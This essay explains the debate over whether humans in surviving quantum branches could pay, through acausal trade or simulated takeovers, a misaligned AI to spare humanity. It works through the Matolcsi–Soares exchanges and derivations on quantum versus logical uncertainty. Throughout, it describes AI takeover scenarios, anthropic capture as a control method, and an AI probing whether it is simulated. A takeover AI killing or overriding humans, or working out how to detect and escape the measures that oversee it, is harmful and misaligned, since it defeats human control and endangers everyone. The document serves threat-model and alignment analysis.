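# Quantum and logical uncertainty about alignment, and whether surviving worlds could pay a misaligned AI to spare humans

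## What is the bargain between worlds that solved alignment and worlds that did not?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems whose goals agree with human interests. Some researchers fear that this effort will fail, and that a system far more capable than people will have some other goal, take control of the world, and kill everyone because it has another use for the planet. There is a small literature, much of it on internet forums, on whether such a misaligned AI might still let people live.

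One argument that a misaligned AI might spare humans draws on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps dividing into separate histories. Perhaps humanity solves alignment in some histories and fails in others. The people who succeed would eventually control a vast amount of matter and energy. They could use some of it as the AIs in the other histories would want, on condition that those AIs spare the humans in their power. The two sides cannot communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. This kind of exchange is called acausal trade, or cross-branch trade when the parties are in different quantum histories.

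### Everett branches and branch weight

Quantum mechanics represents a physical system by a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each state in which the system might be found. An electron's spin, for example, can be in a superposition of up and down, with an amplitude for each. Textbooks give two rules for how the wavefunction changes. It evolves smoothly and predictably under the Schrödinger equation when the system is left alone, and it jumps at random to one of the possible outcomes when somebody measures the system. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size, so an electron with an amplitude of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down should be found up 36% of the time and down 64%.

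In 1957 Hugh Everett III published a dissertation that removed from quantum mechanics the jump to a single outcome on measurement. As Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) describe in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, he treated observers and instruments as ordinary physical systems that obey the same equation as an electron. A physicist who measures an electron's spin then goes into superposition along with it. One part of the wavefunction contains a physicist who saw up, another contains a physicist who saw down, and Everett took both to be real. Contact with air, light and other surroundings suppresses interference between the parts, a process called decoherence, and each part then develops as if it were alone. These separate histories are called Everett branches. They also form outside laboratories, since Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic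 Multiverse*, counts as a "measurement" any physical process that magnifies a microscopic superposition up to everyday scale.

How common an outcome is depends on the total weight of the branches that contain it. A branch's weight is the square of its amplitude's size, the same number that the Born rule uses as a probability. Counting branches instead would make the electron above come out half up and half down, since each result happens once, and that contradicts what experimenters observe. More fundamentally, decoherence is gradual and approximate, so there is no exact number of branches to count. Greaves argues that a person who expects to split should care about her future branches in proportion to their weights. Philosophers still dispute whether this amounts to probability, and some physicists do not believe in the branches at all, but anyone who takes cross-branch trade seriously has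 to use weight this way. In this debate, "20% of branches" means 20% of the weight.

Weights multiply along a history. For example, a device that sends a photon toward a half-silvered mirror and records which way it went acts as a fair quantum coin, and each flip halves the weight. After ten flips, any particular sequence of results has a share of (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. One halving is one bit, so that sequence is 10 bits away, and an outcome b bits away has a share of 2^-b. Twenty bits is about one part in a million, thirty bits is about one part in a billion, and a 20% share is about 2.3 bits.

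The share of an outcome is the total weight of all the branches in which it happens. Each exact sequence of ten coin flips has a share of 1/1024, but the sequences with at least one head add up to 1023/1024. Likewise, any fully detailed history of the coming century has a tiny share, but we can't infer anything about human survival from that. What matters is the surviving share, which is the combined weight of every history in which humanity aligns its AI, by whatever means.

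### The trade, step by step

To see how the bargain works, suppose for simplicity that humanity survives in half of the branches, measured by weight, and a misaligned AI takes control in the other half. This AI wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in this literature of a goal with no human value. It cares about paperclips in every branch, in proportion to the branch's weight.

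1. In the surviving branches, humans and their aligned AI settle a large part of the reachable universe.
2. They work out what sort of AI would have taken over if alignment had failed, and whether that AI would have spared the people under its control.
3. If it would have, they turn ten planets into paperclips. If it would not have, they turn over nothing.
4. In a failed branch, the AI that has just taken control reasons its way through steps 1 to 3. It predicts that the survivors pay only AIs that spare humans, and it leaves the Earth alone.

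The AI gives up one planet in its own branch and gains ten in the survivors' branch. Each branch has half the weight, so on average it loses half a planet and gains five. The branches can no longer affect each other, so the AI's decision does not cause the survivors to give it planets in any ordinary sense. They do so because they correctly predicted its decision, and they would have given nothing to an AI that would have decided otherwise. If survivors are rarer, they have to give more planets to offer the AI the same expected gain.

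Step 2 is the hardest to believe. The survivors never met the AI that killed their counterparts, and it might have wanted almost anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects that some takeovers would lead to paperclips and others to giant gold obelisks, so the survivors would have to spread their payments over all of them. David Matolcsi gives the best answer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). The survivors can re-create the making of many such AIs and sample from the results. If one takeover in a hundred leads to paperclips, the paperclip AIs will receive about a hundredth of the payments. But they also rule only a hundredth of the failed branches, so they give up only a hundredth as much to spare humans. What they receive relative to what they give up is the same as if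 every AI wanted the same thing. Matolcsi adds that he is a little worried about having this wrong, since acausal reasoning is easy to botch. The arithmetic seems right, provided that the survivors' sample is a fair one.

### The version with simulations

Matolcsi prefers to describe the bargain in terms of simulations. The survivors run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI just clever enough to take over its world cannot tell that the world is simulated. The survivors then watch what the AI does after it takes over.

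The survivors want the AI to keep the peace, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leave people alone. It must rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth, and so that people can live there freely for at least a billion years. It has to bind itself this way before it becomes much smarter or better informed, because a later, wiser version might be able to work out whether its world is real. If it complies, the survivors reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe, which it can use as it likes, except to torture sentient beings. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before binding itself, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

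An AI that has taken over an unsimulated world knows that successful civilizations may have run many simulations of exactly this situation, and it cannot tell its own case from theirs. Let s be the probability it gives to being simulated. If it spares the Earth, it gains 10 planets with probability s and loses 1 planet with probability 1 − s, so the deal is worth taking when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9%). Matolcsi expects s to be far higher, because simulated takeovers would outnumber real ones. After binding itself to spare the humans, the AI can conquer the rest of the universe. As it does, it will grow more confident that its world is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much empty space, but by then it can no longer harm the humans.

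Matolcsi says the price of 10 planets is made up, and he offers a rough scale around it. He would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI kills during its takeover. He would pay 2 planets to an AI that permanently leaves only some human population alive and free. He would pay the same to an AI that kills everybody physically but keeps their minds running on computers, if the copies have experiences like the originals'. He would add 10 more planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants do not really mind.

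An AI with a limited goal, such as its own survival, would be easier to bargain with, because it cares little about one more planet and a lot about the threat of being shut down in a simulation. Matolcsi would ask much more of such an AI. It should build a successor that shares human values, apart from a clause protecting its maker, and hand over power. In the simulations, an AI that does this is certain to survive, one that merely leaves people alone has a 50% chance, and one that needlessly harms them has at most a 25% chance.

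Matolcsi thinks the simulation proposal is basically the same as the trade. One reader commented under his essay that the simulations were a distraction from the trade, which was sound without them. For an AI that maximizes expected paperclips, the reader has a point. Such an AI values a million simulations that pay ten planets each exactly as much as one accurate prediction that pays ten million. Another reader pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which young AIs get away with killing everyone, to reassure its own younger self. If only the number of copies counted, the side with more computers would win, and in most branches that might not be the human side. The argument therefore has to rest on what the survivors pay, weighted by how often they exist.

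Matolcsi replies that the first AI to take over may consider only what its actions cause, as many agents do. Such an AI would see no point in pleasing strangers in another branch, but it may well see reason to behave if it suspects that someone is watching and will reward it. Simulations bring that AI into the bargain with few extra resources. They may also be the only way for the survivors to find out which AIs would have kept their side of the bargain.

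### Why anyone would pay

Giving up ten planets to save one is a net loss of planets, but it can make sense for people who value other things too. Someone who does not want her friends and their children to die may happily give up a tiny share of a universe with billions of galaxies to prevent it, since the last few planets add almost nothing to her life. The paperclip AI values each planet as much as the one before, so it gains by giving up one for ten.

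Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being and could fill those ten planets with happy people. Soares suspects that the survivors would turn it down, since he guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. But not everyone would have to agree, because in a future with any diversity of opinion, a minority could pay from its own resources.

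The more serious worry is that even the willing minority might change their minds. They want to buy insurance now because they are afraid of dying, but the premium falls due after a success, when they will be safe, perhaps for a million years. Several commenters told Matolcsi that nothing a person writes today can bind whoever holds the planets later, and one compared it to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi accepted that the promise is not enforceable, but answered that a rich adult would probably honor a childhood vow that cost one hundred-millionth of the fortune. The critic was not persuaded, since people who care about total value might mind losing even that much. The bargain can still work if the AI has some doubt about the promise. In the equal-weight case above, an AI that thinks survivors are only 50% likely to keep their word still expects five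 planets for the one it gives up.

### From Nelson to Matolcsi

The earliest version of this bargain that Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson imagined a rogue AI that is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware so that it can finish some enormous calculation. He proposed promising publicly, in advance, that if a friendly AI came first, he would ask it to re-create the rogue one with the same beliefs and observations. The copy would lose its power supply if it tried to destroy mankind, but would get to finish its calculation if it reformed. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it was not the copy.

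On the blog where he posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson described his proposal as a possible last line of defense and listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its makers might build in an axiom that its world is real, or it might evolve one. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or it might have a fixed aversion to being manipulated. He thought the chance of success was small but worth having, given the stakes. He also found a precedent with a human in place of the AI. The philosopher Adam Elga had argued in 2004 that a villain, Dr. Evil, should let himself be deterred if he cannot tell whether he is the original or a duplicate facing torture, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

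Nick Bostrom named the idea anthropic capture in a brief passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, places it among other ways of limiting what an AI can do, such as sealing it off from the outside world or shutting it down when it crosses a tripwire. These early versions were mostly about making the AI doubt its surroundings, and less about who would be rich enough to run the simulations.

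Soares raised this question in a 2022 essay against the hope that decision theory would save humanity. He argued that people with present-day technology could not fool a superintelligence, that nobody can buy half a universe with less than half a universe, and that a sensible AI ignores threats. Matolcsi accepts most of this and designed his proposal to avoid these objections. His simulators are far-future civilizations that solved alignment, they ask for one planet and offer more than one, and even an AI that refuses gets its server, so the offer is not a threat. A commenter had already suggested much the same thing to Soares, asking about neighboring Everett branches in which humanity succeeds. Soares answered that the survivors might be far too rare to pay. A person may think success is 20% likely, he wrote, without thinking that it happens in 20% of the branches that start from here.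 He guessed that the result is already "grossly overdetermined", meaning that existing conditions fix it so firmly that almost no quantum accident would change it.

### A coin and a digit of pi

Soares's answer depends on the difference between quantum and logical uncertainty. Someone flips a quantum coin and covers the result. A bystander who says "50% heads" is expressing quantum uncertainty. Both results occur, each in a branch with half the weight, and he doesn't know which branch he is in. If he then sees tails, a near-copy of him sees heads in a branch of equal weight, so a trader in the tails branch has somebody to trade with.

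Nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7. This is logical uncertainty, which enough reasoning alone would remove. The digit is the same in every branch, so the 10% describes only our ignorance. If the digit turns out to be 4, there is no branch where it is 7, and so no one there to bargain with. Only updateless agents, which stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning the digit, could still make the trade.

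Success at alignment could involve either logical or quantum uncertainty. Whether a given training method produces an AI with humane goals might be a fact about algorithms that, like a digit of pi, is the same in every branch. Which laboratory gets there first, who runs it, and whether a government steps in might depend on accidents that differ between branches. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that too few branches starting from here survive for the survivors to be able to pay, but Soares thinks this is probably the case.

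## How can success be 20% likely and yet happen in almost no branches?

Soares's remark about the 20% was a reply to a commenter who argued that if alignment isn't completely impossible, the branches where humanity succeeds should have roughly as much weight as the branches where it fails. Soares explained the mistake by comparing it to uncertainty about the speed of light. Someone might reasonably put the chance that anything can travel faster than light above one in a billion without thinking that one photon in every billion does so, because her doubt is about a law that is the same for every photon.

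A commenter in the forum thread *quantum versus logical bombs* illustrated the difference by imagining humanity spread across ten planets. One option carries a 9-in-10 chance of killing everybody, decided by a fact of logic such as a digit of pi. The other destroys nine planets for certain. The expected loss is nine planets either way, and the commenter asked whether any ethically relevant difference remained. The difference matters a great deal for a rescue, because the certain option always leaves a planet of survivors who might do something for the others, while the gamble leaves nobody if it goes badly.

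### Being unsure about the share

Let q be the surviving share, counted here from the present. It has a definite value whether or not anyone knows it. Someone who knew that q was 0.2 should say that success is 20% likely, because that is her chance of ending up in a surviving branch. For someone who doesn't know q, the probability of success is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In symbols, P(success) = E[q], where E stands for the average.

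Soares did not calculate what this implies after an AI has taken over, and the derivations below are this report's own. They start with two people who both say success is 20% likely.

Anna is sure that q = 0.2. Ben gives a 20% chance that alignment is easy, with q = 0.999, and an 80% chance that it is hard, with q = 10^-12 (about 2^-40). His probability of success is 0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 10^-12, or about 0.1998. In a survey, both would put the chance of success at about 20%.

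Ben's beliefs fit the pattern Soares described, in which the outcome is overdetermined but people don't know which way. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gave a similar example, in which a person might be 50/50 on success because she can't tell whether "the underlying facts of computer science" allow a civilization to bumble its way into alignment or put the task far beyond it.

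Ben may also be ignorant of facts that he couldn't work out by reasoning alone. Another comment in the same discussion mentions how open the public is to argument, and how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted. If these facts about the present are already settled, every branch that starts from here shares them, and they push q toward 0 or 1 just as a fact about algorithms would.

Working on AI safety still makes sense even if the outcome is this firmly determined, because the work people do is among the conditions that determine it. When Matolcsi asked why anyone would do such work, one reply asked whether a person in a fully deterministic universe, not knowing if it would survive, would give up on it because its fate was already determined.

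### What a takeover reveals

An AI that is considering the bargain has already taken over, so it has evidence that Anna and Ben did not have when they gave their 20%. Takeovers happen in a larger share of branches, by weight, when q is low. By Bayes' rule, the AI should therefore multiply the credence in each value of q by 1 − q, the share of branches that fail, and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

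This makes no difference to Anna, who considered only one value of q, so she still thinks a fifth of the branches survived. If we draw 10,000 histories at random according to Ben's beliefs, alignment is easy in 2,000 of them and fails in 0.1% of those, which is 2 histories. In the other 8,000 alignment is hard, and practically all of them end in a takeover. That makes 8,002 takeovers, 2 of them in easy worlds, so Ben should now think there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that q is high. In all likelihood q is one in a trillion, and there are almost no payers. His average for q has fallen from 20% to 0.025%.

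Most people are neither as sure as Anna nor as divided as Ben. Clara, say, also gives success 20%, but her beliefs are spread evenly over every value of q from 0 to 0.4. After a takeover her average falls only to about 18%. The general rule is

E[q | takeover] = E[q] − Var(q) / (1 − E[q]),

where Var(q) is the variance, a measure of how far apart the values are that a person takes seriously. (It follows from the adjustment above, since the new average is E[q(1 − q)] / (1 − E[q]).) Anna's variance is 0 and Clara's is about 0.013. With an average of 20%, the variance can't exceed 0.16, and a person reaches that limit only by putting all her belief on 0 and 1. Ben's variance is 0.1597, so he loses nearly everything.

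So to tell whether to expect any payers, a person needs to estimate how low q might be, as well as the probability of success. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay gave both: a 35% chance of takeover, and a guess that even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of civilizations in a position like humanity's would avoid one. The guess covers civilizations in general, not just the branches that start from the present, but the same arithmetic applies. If a takeover occurred, the commenter's chance of being in the worst tenth of cases would rise from 10% to 20%, but even those cases would have plenty of payers.

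Soares is much closer to Ben. He doubted that the surviving branches would have much to offer "in the case where we die", because he expected failure to be correlated across branches. Matolcsi overlooked this when asking in the essay whether Soares thinks "we have literally 0% chance" of solving alignment. Ben gives it a 20% chance, but after a takeover would still expect humans to have survived in almost no other branches. In the comments, Matolcsi accepted the distinction and disagreed only about the share of branches where humans survive.

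### The odds of being paid

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should look at the ratio of surviving weight to failed weight, q/(1 − q). Suppose, as before, that the survivors give the AI ten planets and the AI gives up one. The AI gives up its planet in branches with a total weight of 1 − q and receives ten in branches with a total weight of q, so it receives 10 × q/(1 − q) planets for each one it gives up. If q is 0.2, the ratio is 0.25 and the AI receives 2.5 planets for each one it gives up, so the deal benefits it.

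It might seem that Ben's AI should expect far less than Anna's, since his average for q has collapsed. In fact the average of q/(1 − q) after a takeover is the same for both of them. To see why, take any value of q in which a person has credence p. After a takeover, her credence in it becomes

p × (1 − q) / (1 − E[q]).

To find the average ratio, multiply this by q/(1 − q). The two factors of 1 − q cancel, leaving p × q / (1 − E[q]). Adding up the results for all the values gives

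E[q/(1 − q) | takeover] = E[q] / (1 − E[q]).

The right-hand side depends only on the probability of success that the person started with. For anyone who says 20%, it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Ben's case can be checked directly. He has 1 chance in 4,001 of a ratio of 999, and otherwise a ratio of about one in a trillion, and 999/4,001 is 0.2497. (The small shortfall is there because his probability of success was really 19.98%.)

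| | Anna | Clara | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about q | exactly 0.2 | evenly spread from 0 to 0.4 | 20% on 0.999, 80% on 10^-12 |
| Probability of success | 20% | 20% | 19.98% |
| Average q after a takeover | 20% | 18.3% | 0.025% |
| Average q/(1 − q) after a takeover | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2497 |
| Chance that an AI accepts ten planets once it knows q | 100% | 73% | 0.025% |

The identity fails if a person gives any credence to q being exactly 1, as in a thought experiment from Miller and Turchin. A man guesses the tenth digit of pi and goes to sleep, and during the night someone flips seven quantum coins. He dies in his sleep unless his guess was right or all seven coins land heads. He lives in every branch if the guess was right, so q = 1, and in 1 branch out of 128 if it was wrong. His chance of waking up is about 10.7%, so the identity would give an average ratio of surviving to dead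 branches of 0.12. But in any branch where he has died, his guess must have been wrong, so the true ratio is 1/127, or about 0.008. Miller and Turchin compare the guess to the possibility that pessimists about AI are mistaken, and the coins to humanity getting extremely lucky.

The corrected formula subtracts the credence in q = 1 from the numerator, giving (E[q] − P(q = 1)) / (1 − E[q]). A credence in q = 0 needs no correction, because it adds nothing to either side of the identity. Someone who thinks q is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 should conclude from a takeover that there are no payers, so their average ratio is 0 instead of 0.25.

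Shares of exactly 0 or 1 are probably unrealistic for something as messy as the fate of humanity, since quantum mechanics leaves a tiny amplitude for almost any outcome the laws of physics permit. But the identity becomes less comforting as q approaches 1 in the easy case. If Ben had put the easy case at q = 0.999999, then after a takeover he would have 1 chance in 4 million of being in the easy case, where the ratio would be about a million to one. The average ratio would still be 0.25.

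### Before or after the AI works out q

Ben's average comes almost entirely from the 1-in-4,000 case. At a price of ten planets, the deal is like a lottery ticket that costs one planet, has 1 chance in 4,001 of winning 9,990, and otherwise pays a hundred-billionth of a planet. The ticket pays about 2.5 planets on average, so a paperclip maximizer that shared Ben's uncertainty ought to buy it, since it wouldn't know which world it was in. It would need no unusual theory of rationality beyond a willingness to trade across branches.

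Once the AI has worked out q, ten planets are worth accepting only if q is above 1/11, by the same arithmetic as in the version with simulations. Anna's AI still accepts. Clara's has a 73% chance of finding that q is high enough. In 4,000 cases out of 4,001, Ben's finds that q is a trillionth and turns the offer down. Survivors could offer more than ten planets when q is low, but below some value of q they couldn't offer enough.

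If the AI decides before it knows q, then on Ben's view humans live in nearly every case, either because alignment succeeded or because the AI took the deal. If it works out q first, they live in about 20% of cases, and the bargain adds only 0.02 percentage points to their chances.

Simulations don't get around this. Suppose each surviving branch runs exactly one simulated takeover. There is then one simulation for every surviving branch and one real takeover for every failed one, so the AI's probability of being in a simulation equals its average value for q before it takes any takeover into account. For both Anna and Ben that is about 20%, well above the threshold of 1/11. But if the AI can establish that q is a trillionth, its probability of being in a simulation falls to a trillionth too. To get back above the threshold, the survivors would have to run about a hundred billion simulations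 in each branch and promise ten planets in every one.

One of Matolcsi's readers pointed out that even if alignment was so hard that humans would never have solved it, an AI would need evidence to be sure of that, and might have to commit to sparing humans before it had gathered any. The reply was that superintelligences can take as long as they like to work things out in acausal trade. An AI might also commit early because it prefers a policy that is good on average, as *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* recommends for bets on the digits of pi.

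Another weakness of Ben's average is that it assumes the same price in both worlds. In the easy world, the failed branches have only a thousandth of the weight of the surviving ones, so the survivors could persuade an AI that knows q by offering little more than a thousandth of a planet. Suppose they offer a hundredth of a planet, ten times what they need. An AI that does not yet know q expects 0.0025 planets in return for each one it gives up, so it refuses. It would accept only if the survivors in the easy world paid thousands of times more than they need to save the people in their own failed branches. The extra payment would be for people in the hard world, which the survivors would by then know never existed.

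## How small a share of surviving branches could still pay?

Survivors can make up for a low q by offering more, but they can't offer more than they own. So there is a smallest q at which the bargain still works, which depends on how much the survivors would give and how much an AI loses by sparing people.

### The paying threshold

Let c be the fraction of its resources that the AI loses by sparing humans, and let f be the fraction of their resources that the survivors hand over. Suppose that both sides control universes of the same size. As in the ten-planet case, a paperclip maximizer weighs its gain by q and its loss by 1 − q, so the trade benefits it if q × f is greater than (1 − q) × c, or equivalently if

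q/(1 − q) > c/f.

When q is small, 1 − q is almost 1, so the condition is roughly that q must be greater than c/f.

An AI about to settle billions of galaxies would lose very little by giving up one planet, but it would lose more by delaying its expansion. The fastest way to start might be to turn the whole Earth into factories for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. An AI that had to keep the Earth habitable might launch its probes later, and by then the expansion of the universe would have put some galaxies permanently out of reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. This gives c = 2 × 10^-10.

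Suppose the survivors pay a millionth of what they own, so f = 10^-6. Then c/f is 2 × 10^-4, and the trade works if q is above about 1 in 5,000, or 12 bits. A millionth is a small amount to ask for. If humanity divided the reachable universe equally among 8 billion people, 8,000 of them could cover the payment with their whole shares, or 800,000 could with 1% of theirs.

Matolcsi's own figures are more cautious, because he allows for alien civilizations expanding toward us. He thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would already have taken the Earth, and concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million by delaying a year. He thinks people would readily give up one part in 10 million. With these figures, c/f is 1/10, so q has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi's claim that only astronomically low odds of success would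 defeat his argument is true if the AI loses only a planet, but not if it loses a year.

The AI could avoid the delay by killing everyone and bringing them back. One commenter on the essay thought it might make quick brain scans and revive humanity a few years later. It would then lose only the place where it put them, which would be at most one star. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that a radio signal sent from Earth will ever pass only about 2 × 10^21 stars, so one star is about 5 × 10^-22 of what anyone could reach. The table gives the smallest q at which the trade works.

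| What the AI loses | Survivors pay 1 part in 10 million | Survivors pay 1 part in a million | Survivors pay everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year, with aliens expanding toward it | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| A year, with no aliens | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| One star | 2^-48 | 2^-51 | 2^-71 |

If survivors pay a millionth and q is between 1 in 5,000 and 2^-51, they can afford to have people revived, but not to have them left alive.

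A year's delay might be too high an estimate of the cost. Matolcsi points out that a careful AI may want to think for a long time before launching probes it could lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. But the commenter who suggested the brain scans thought much of the cost came from risk, since every extra year gives someone time to build a rival AI. If sparing humans raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million, c would be 10^-6. Survivors who paid a millionth would then need to hold half of all the branch weight. Matolcsi answered that a takeover could well be violent, but he didn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in it. He is probably right about an AI that has already disarmed everybody, and for that AI the delay is the larger cost.

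### Two attempts to move the threshold

Matolcsi suggested that the survivors could make an AI doubt its own estimate of q. They could simulate Earths whose people are less prepared than the real ones, so that an AI that thought its makers hopeless would suspect that more capable humans were simulating it. They could put the simulated Earth in a much smaller cosmos, to suggest that the world outside is far richer. Or they could tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances, which would leave every AI unable to trust its own estimate. None of this increases the survivors' resources. One reply was that these measures only work on an AI with a poor decision theory, which seems correct for the paperclip maximizer.

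Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, argued from negotiation theory that simulations can't improve the terms. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they may settle on Bob keeping a slice roughly proportional to his chance of winning. If humanity's slice is only enough for one more year of life, he wrote, humanity gets only that year. The formula above has a similar limit. Because f can't be more than 1, the survivors can never make up for a loss greater than q/(1 − q). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with a guess that one part in 100 million of expected resources would be enough to keep humans from being killed. If the survivors pay a millionth, that requires a q of 1%.

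Soares thinks humans might have to offer more, because other parties can make offers too. An AI in another failed branch might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI turns one of its own into staples. Matolcsi doubted that such an AI could outbid humans, and the arithmetic supports him. Let the staple AI's branch have weight w and the paperclip AI's branch weight v. If the staple AI gives up x planets to gain one, it benefits only if v is greater than w × x, while the paperclip AI benefits only if w × x is greater than v. These can't both be true, so two maximizers who value every planet equally can't both gain from a trade unless one of them can make the other's goods with fewer resources. Humans can offer a better deal because they value their last planets much less than their first.

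### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares supposed in 2022 that humanity was "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory", as if 75 quantum coins all had to land the right way. Humanity would then survive in a 2^-75 share of branches, or about 1 in 3.8 × 10^22. Even if the survivors gave up all their matter, he wrote, they would struggle to buy a single star for people in the branches that lost.

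*A Map of the Universe* puts about 6 × 10^22 stars in the observable universe, so survivors who owned all of them could offer the equivalent of 1.6 stars. But most of those stars are too far away for anyone to reach. If we count only the 2 × 10^21 that a signal could reach, the offer is worth about a twentieth of a star and the limit falls from 75 coincidences to about 71, which is a small difference for a rough calculation.

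Matolcsi took 2^-75 to be a probability of success, and much of the argument that followed was about whether anyone could believe it. Soares explained that it was the "can you buy a star" threshold and that he hadn't been trying to estimate the odds. He does have a guess about the odds, which is that people who fail would find versions of themselves surviving in far less than 2^-75 of the branches. He was less sure about branches counted from the present. If Earth is doomed, he guessed that it would take more than 75 coin flips to save it now, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail and might change his mind. (He thinks 75 would very likely be enough if they were counted from 50 years ago.)

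Soares suggests, as a rule of thumb, that rescuing a population that is nowhere near solving alignment takes about as many lucky bits as specifying a friendly AI would, given what those people already know. That seems about right if luck has to supply the solution. But luck could also provide more time, or more capable people to work on the problem, which might need far fewer bits. For example, Matolcsi imagines a nuclear strike on Taiwan that halts chip development, while El Salvador's president hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalizes experiments that succeed.

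The surviving share is the sum over all such routes, so their number also matters. A thousand separate routes, each requiring 75 coincidences, would give a share of about 2^-65. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that all possible routes together add up to only 2^-75.

### Bed nets

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that a tiny q is hard to reconcile with Soares's choice of work. If the outcome is so firmly fixed, they said, he should be raising money for malaria bed nets, where the years of life saved are fairly easy to calculate.

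Their argument assumes that quantum accidents affect who is born, which Soares also thinks is likely. Matolcsi pointed out that Soares was conceived instead of a less gifted sibling because of such an accident. So if all the quantum accidents of the last 50 years together change the chance of success by at most 2^-75, Soares's career can't change it by more than that.

Greenblatt guessed that Soares was 35, and supposed that the chance of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. He thought that if the difference were much smaller, Soares might have reason to do something else. If a single 50/50 accident decided whether Soares was born, then half the branches since that time contain him, and the share of those that avoid a takeover is higher by 10^-10. So the surviving share of all branches from 35 years ago must be at least half of 10^-10, which is about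 two trillion times 2^-75.

He made a similar estimate for the last ten years. Perhaps ten bits of luck, acting through the weather or through which children are born, would spare Soares an illness and give him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would lower the chance of takeover by about 1 in 10 trillion. The branches with this luck have a weight of 2^-10, or about a thousandth. The extra week therefore adds about 10^-16 to the surviving share, still more than three million times 2^-75.

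Matolcsi applied the argument to the year ahead. He thought that anyone as important to the work as Soares has at least a 0.1% chance each year of death, serious illness or a career-ending scandal, and that smaller setbacks are much more common. He estimated that a branch at the 90th percentile of luck would get about a hundredth of a year more of such a person's work than the median branch. If the total surviving share is 2^-75, the share among the luckiest tenth of branches is at most ten times that, or about 2^-72. So an extra hundredth of a year of work adds at most about 2^-72 to the surviving share, and a full year at most about 2^-65. (Matolcsi gave a looser limit of 2^-62.) He conceded that even this might justify the work, given how much is at stake, but he thought malaria would be the better cause if the surviving share were 2^-100.

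Even if all of this is right, survivors may not be able to pay. Greenblatt admitted that a surviving share of only 1 in 10 billion branches is "rough from a trade perspective". At that share, survivors would need to hand over twice everything they own to make up for a one-year delay. Matolcsi said that Soares could accept a true share of 1 in a billion and still have good reason to do his work. Survivors would then have to pay a fifth of everything they own for the same delay. If the price were one star instead, they could easily pay it in both cases. Both shares are lower limits, though, because they count only one person's luck, and other people's luck would add to the total.

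### Which worlds should guide action

Soares agreed that the share is well above 2^-75 in some of the worlds he considers plausible, and that these are the worlds that make his choices matter. He doesn't know whether his work can affect humanity's survival, but he acts as though it can, because otherwise his choices make no difference to that outcome. He can still believe that worlds where it can't are much more common. Another commenter added that someone whose own career makes no difference might work on alignment for the same reasons that people vote.

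Matolcsi had thought Soares might argue that his decisions were correlated with those of similar people in worlds where success was in the balance. In that case, Matolcsi asked, why couldn't we also make insurance contracts with those people? But Soares's argument requires only ordinary uncertainty about which world he is in, not correlation, while an insurance contract works only if the other people exist. If success depends on a fact about algorithms, a world where success is in the balance may be like a world where a digit of pi is different, and then it exists in no branch.

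Greenblatt noticed the weak point in his own argument, which is that he had averaged over logical facts, some of which would make Soares very helpful and others useless, when what matters is the effect on the quantum branches. His estimate therefore puts a lower limit on the average of q across everything a person believes possible. Someone who gives success a 20% chance already accepts an average of 20%, so they learn nothing new about the average from this limit. The limit does rule out believing that nobody's work could matter in any possible world.

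It rules out little else. Suppose, for example, that Daniel works on AI safety and considers three possibilities. The middle column of the table shows how much his whole career changes humanity's chances.

| | Credence now | q | Effect of his career | Credence after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19.5% | 0.999 | almost none | 0.02% |
| Contested | 1% | 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.6% |
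| Hard | 79.5% | 2^-100 | almost none | 99.4% |

Daniel's probability of success is 20%. The average effect of his career is 1% of 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 billion, which matches Greenblatt's figure, so Daniel passes the bed-net test. But if an AI takes over, there is a 99.4% chance that q is 2^-100, in which case survivors who gave up everything could buy less than two billionths of a star.

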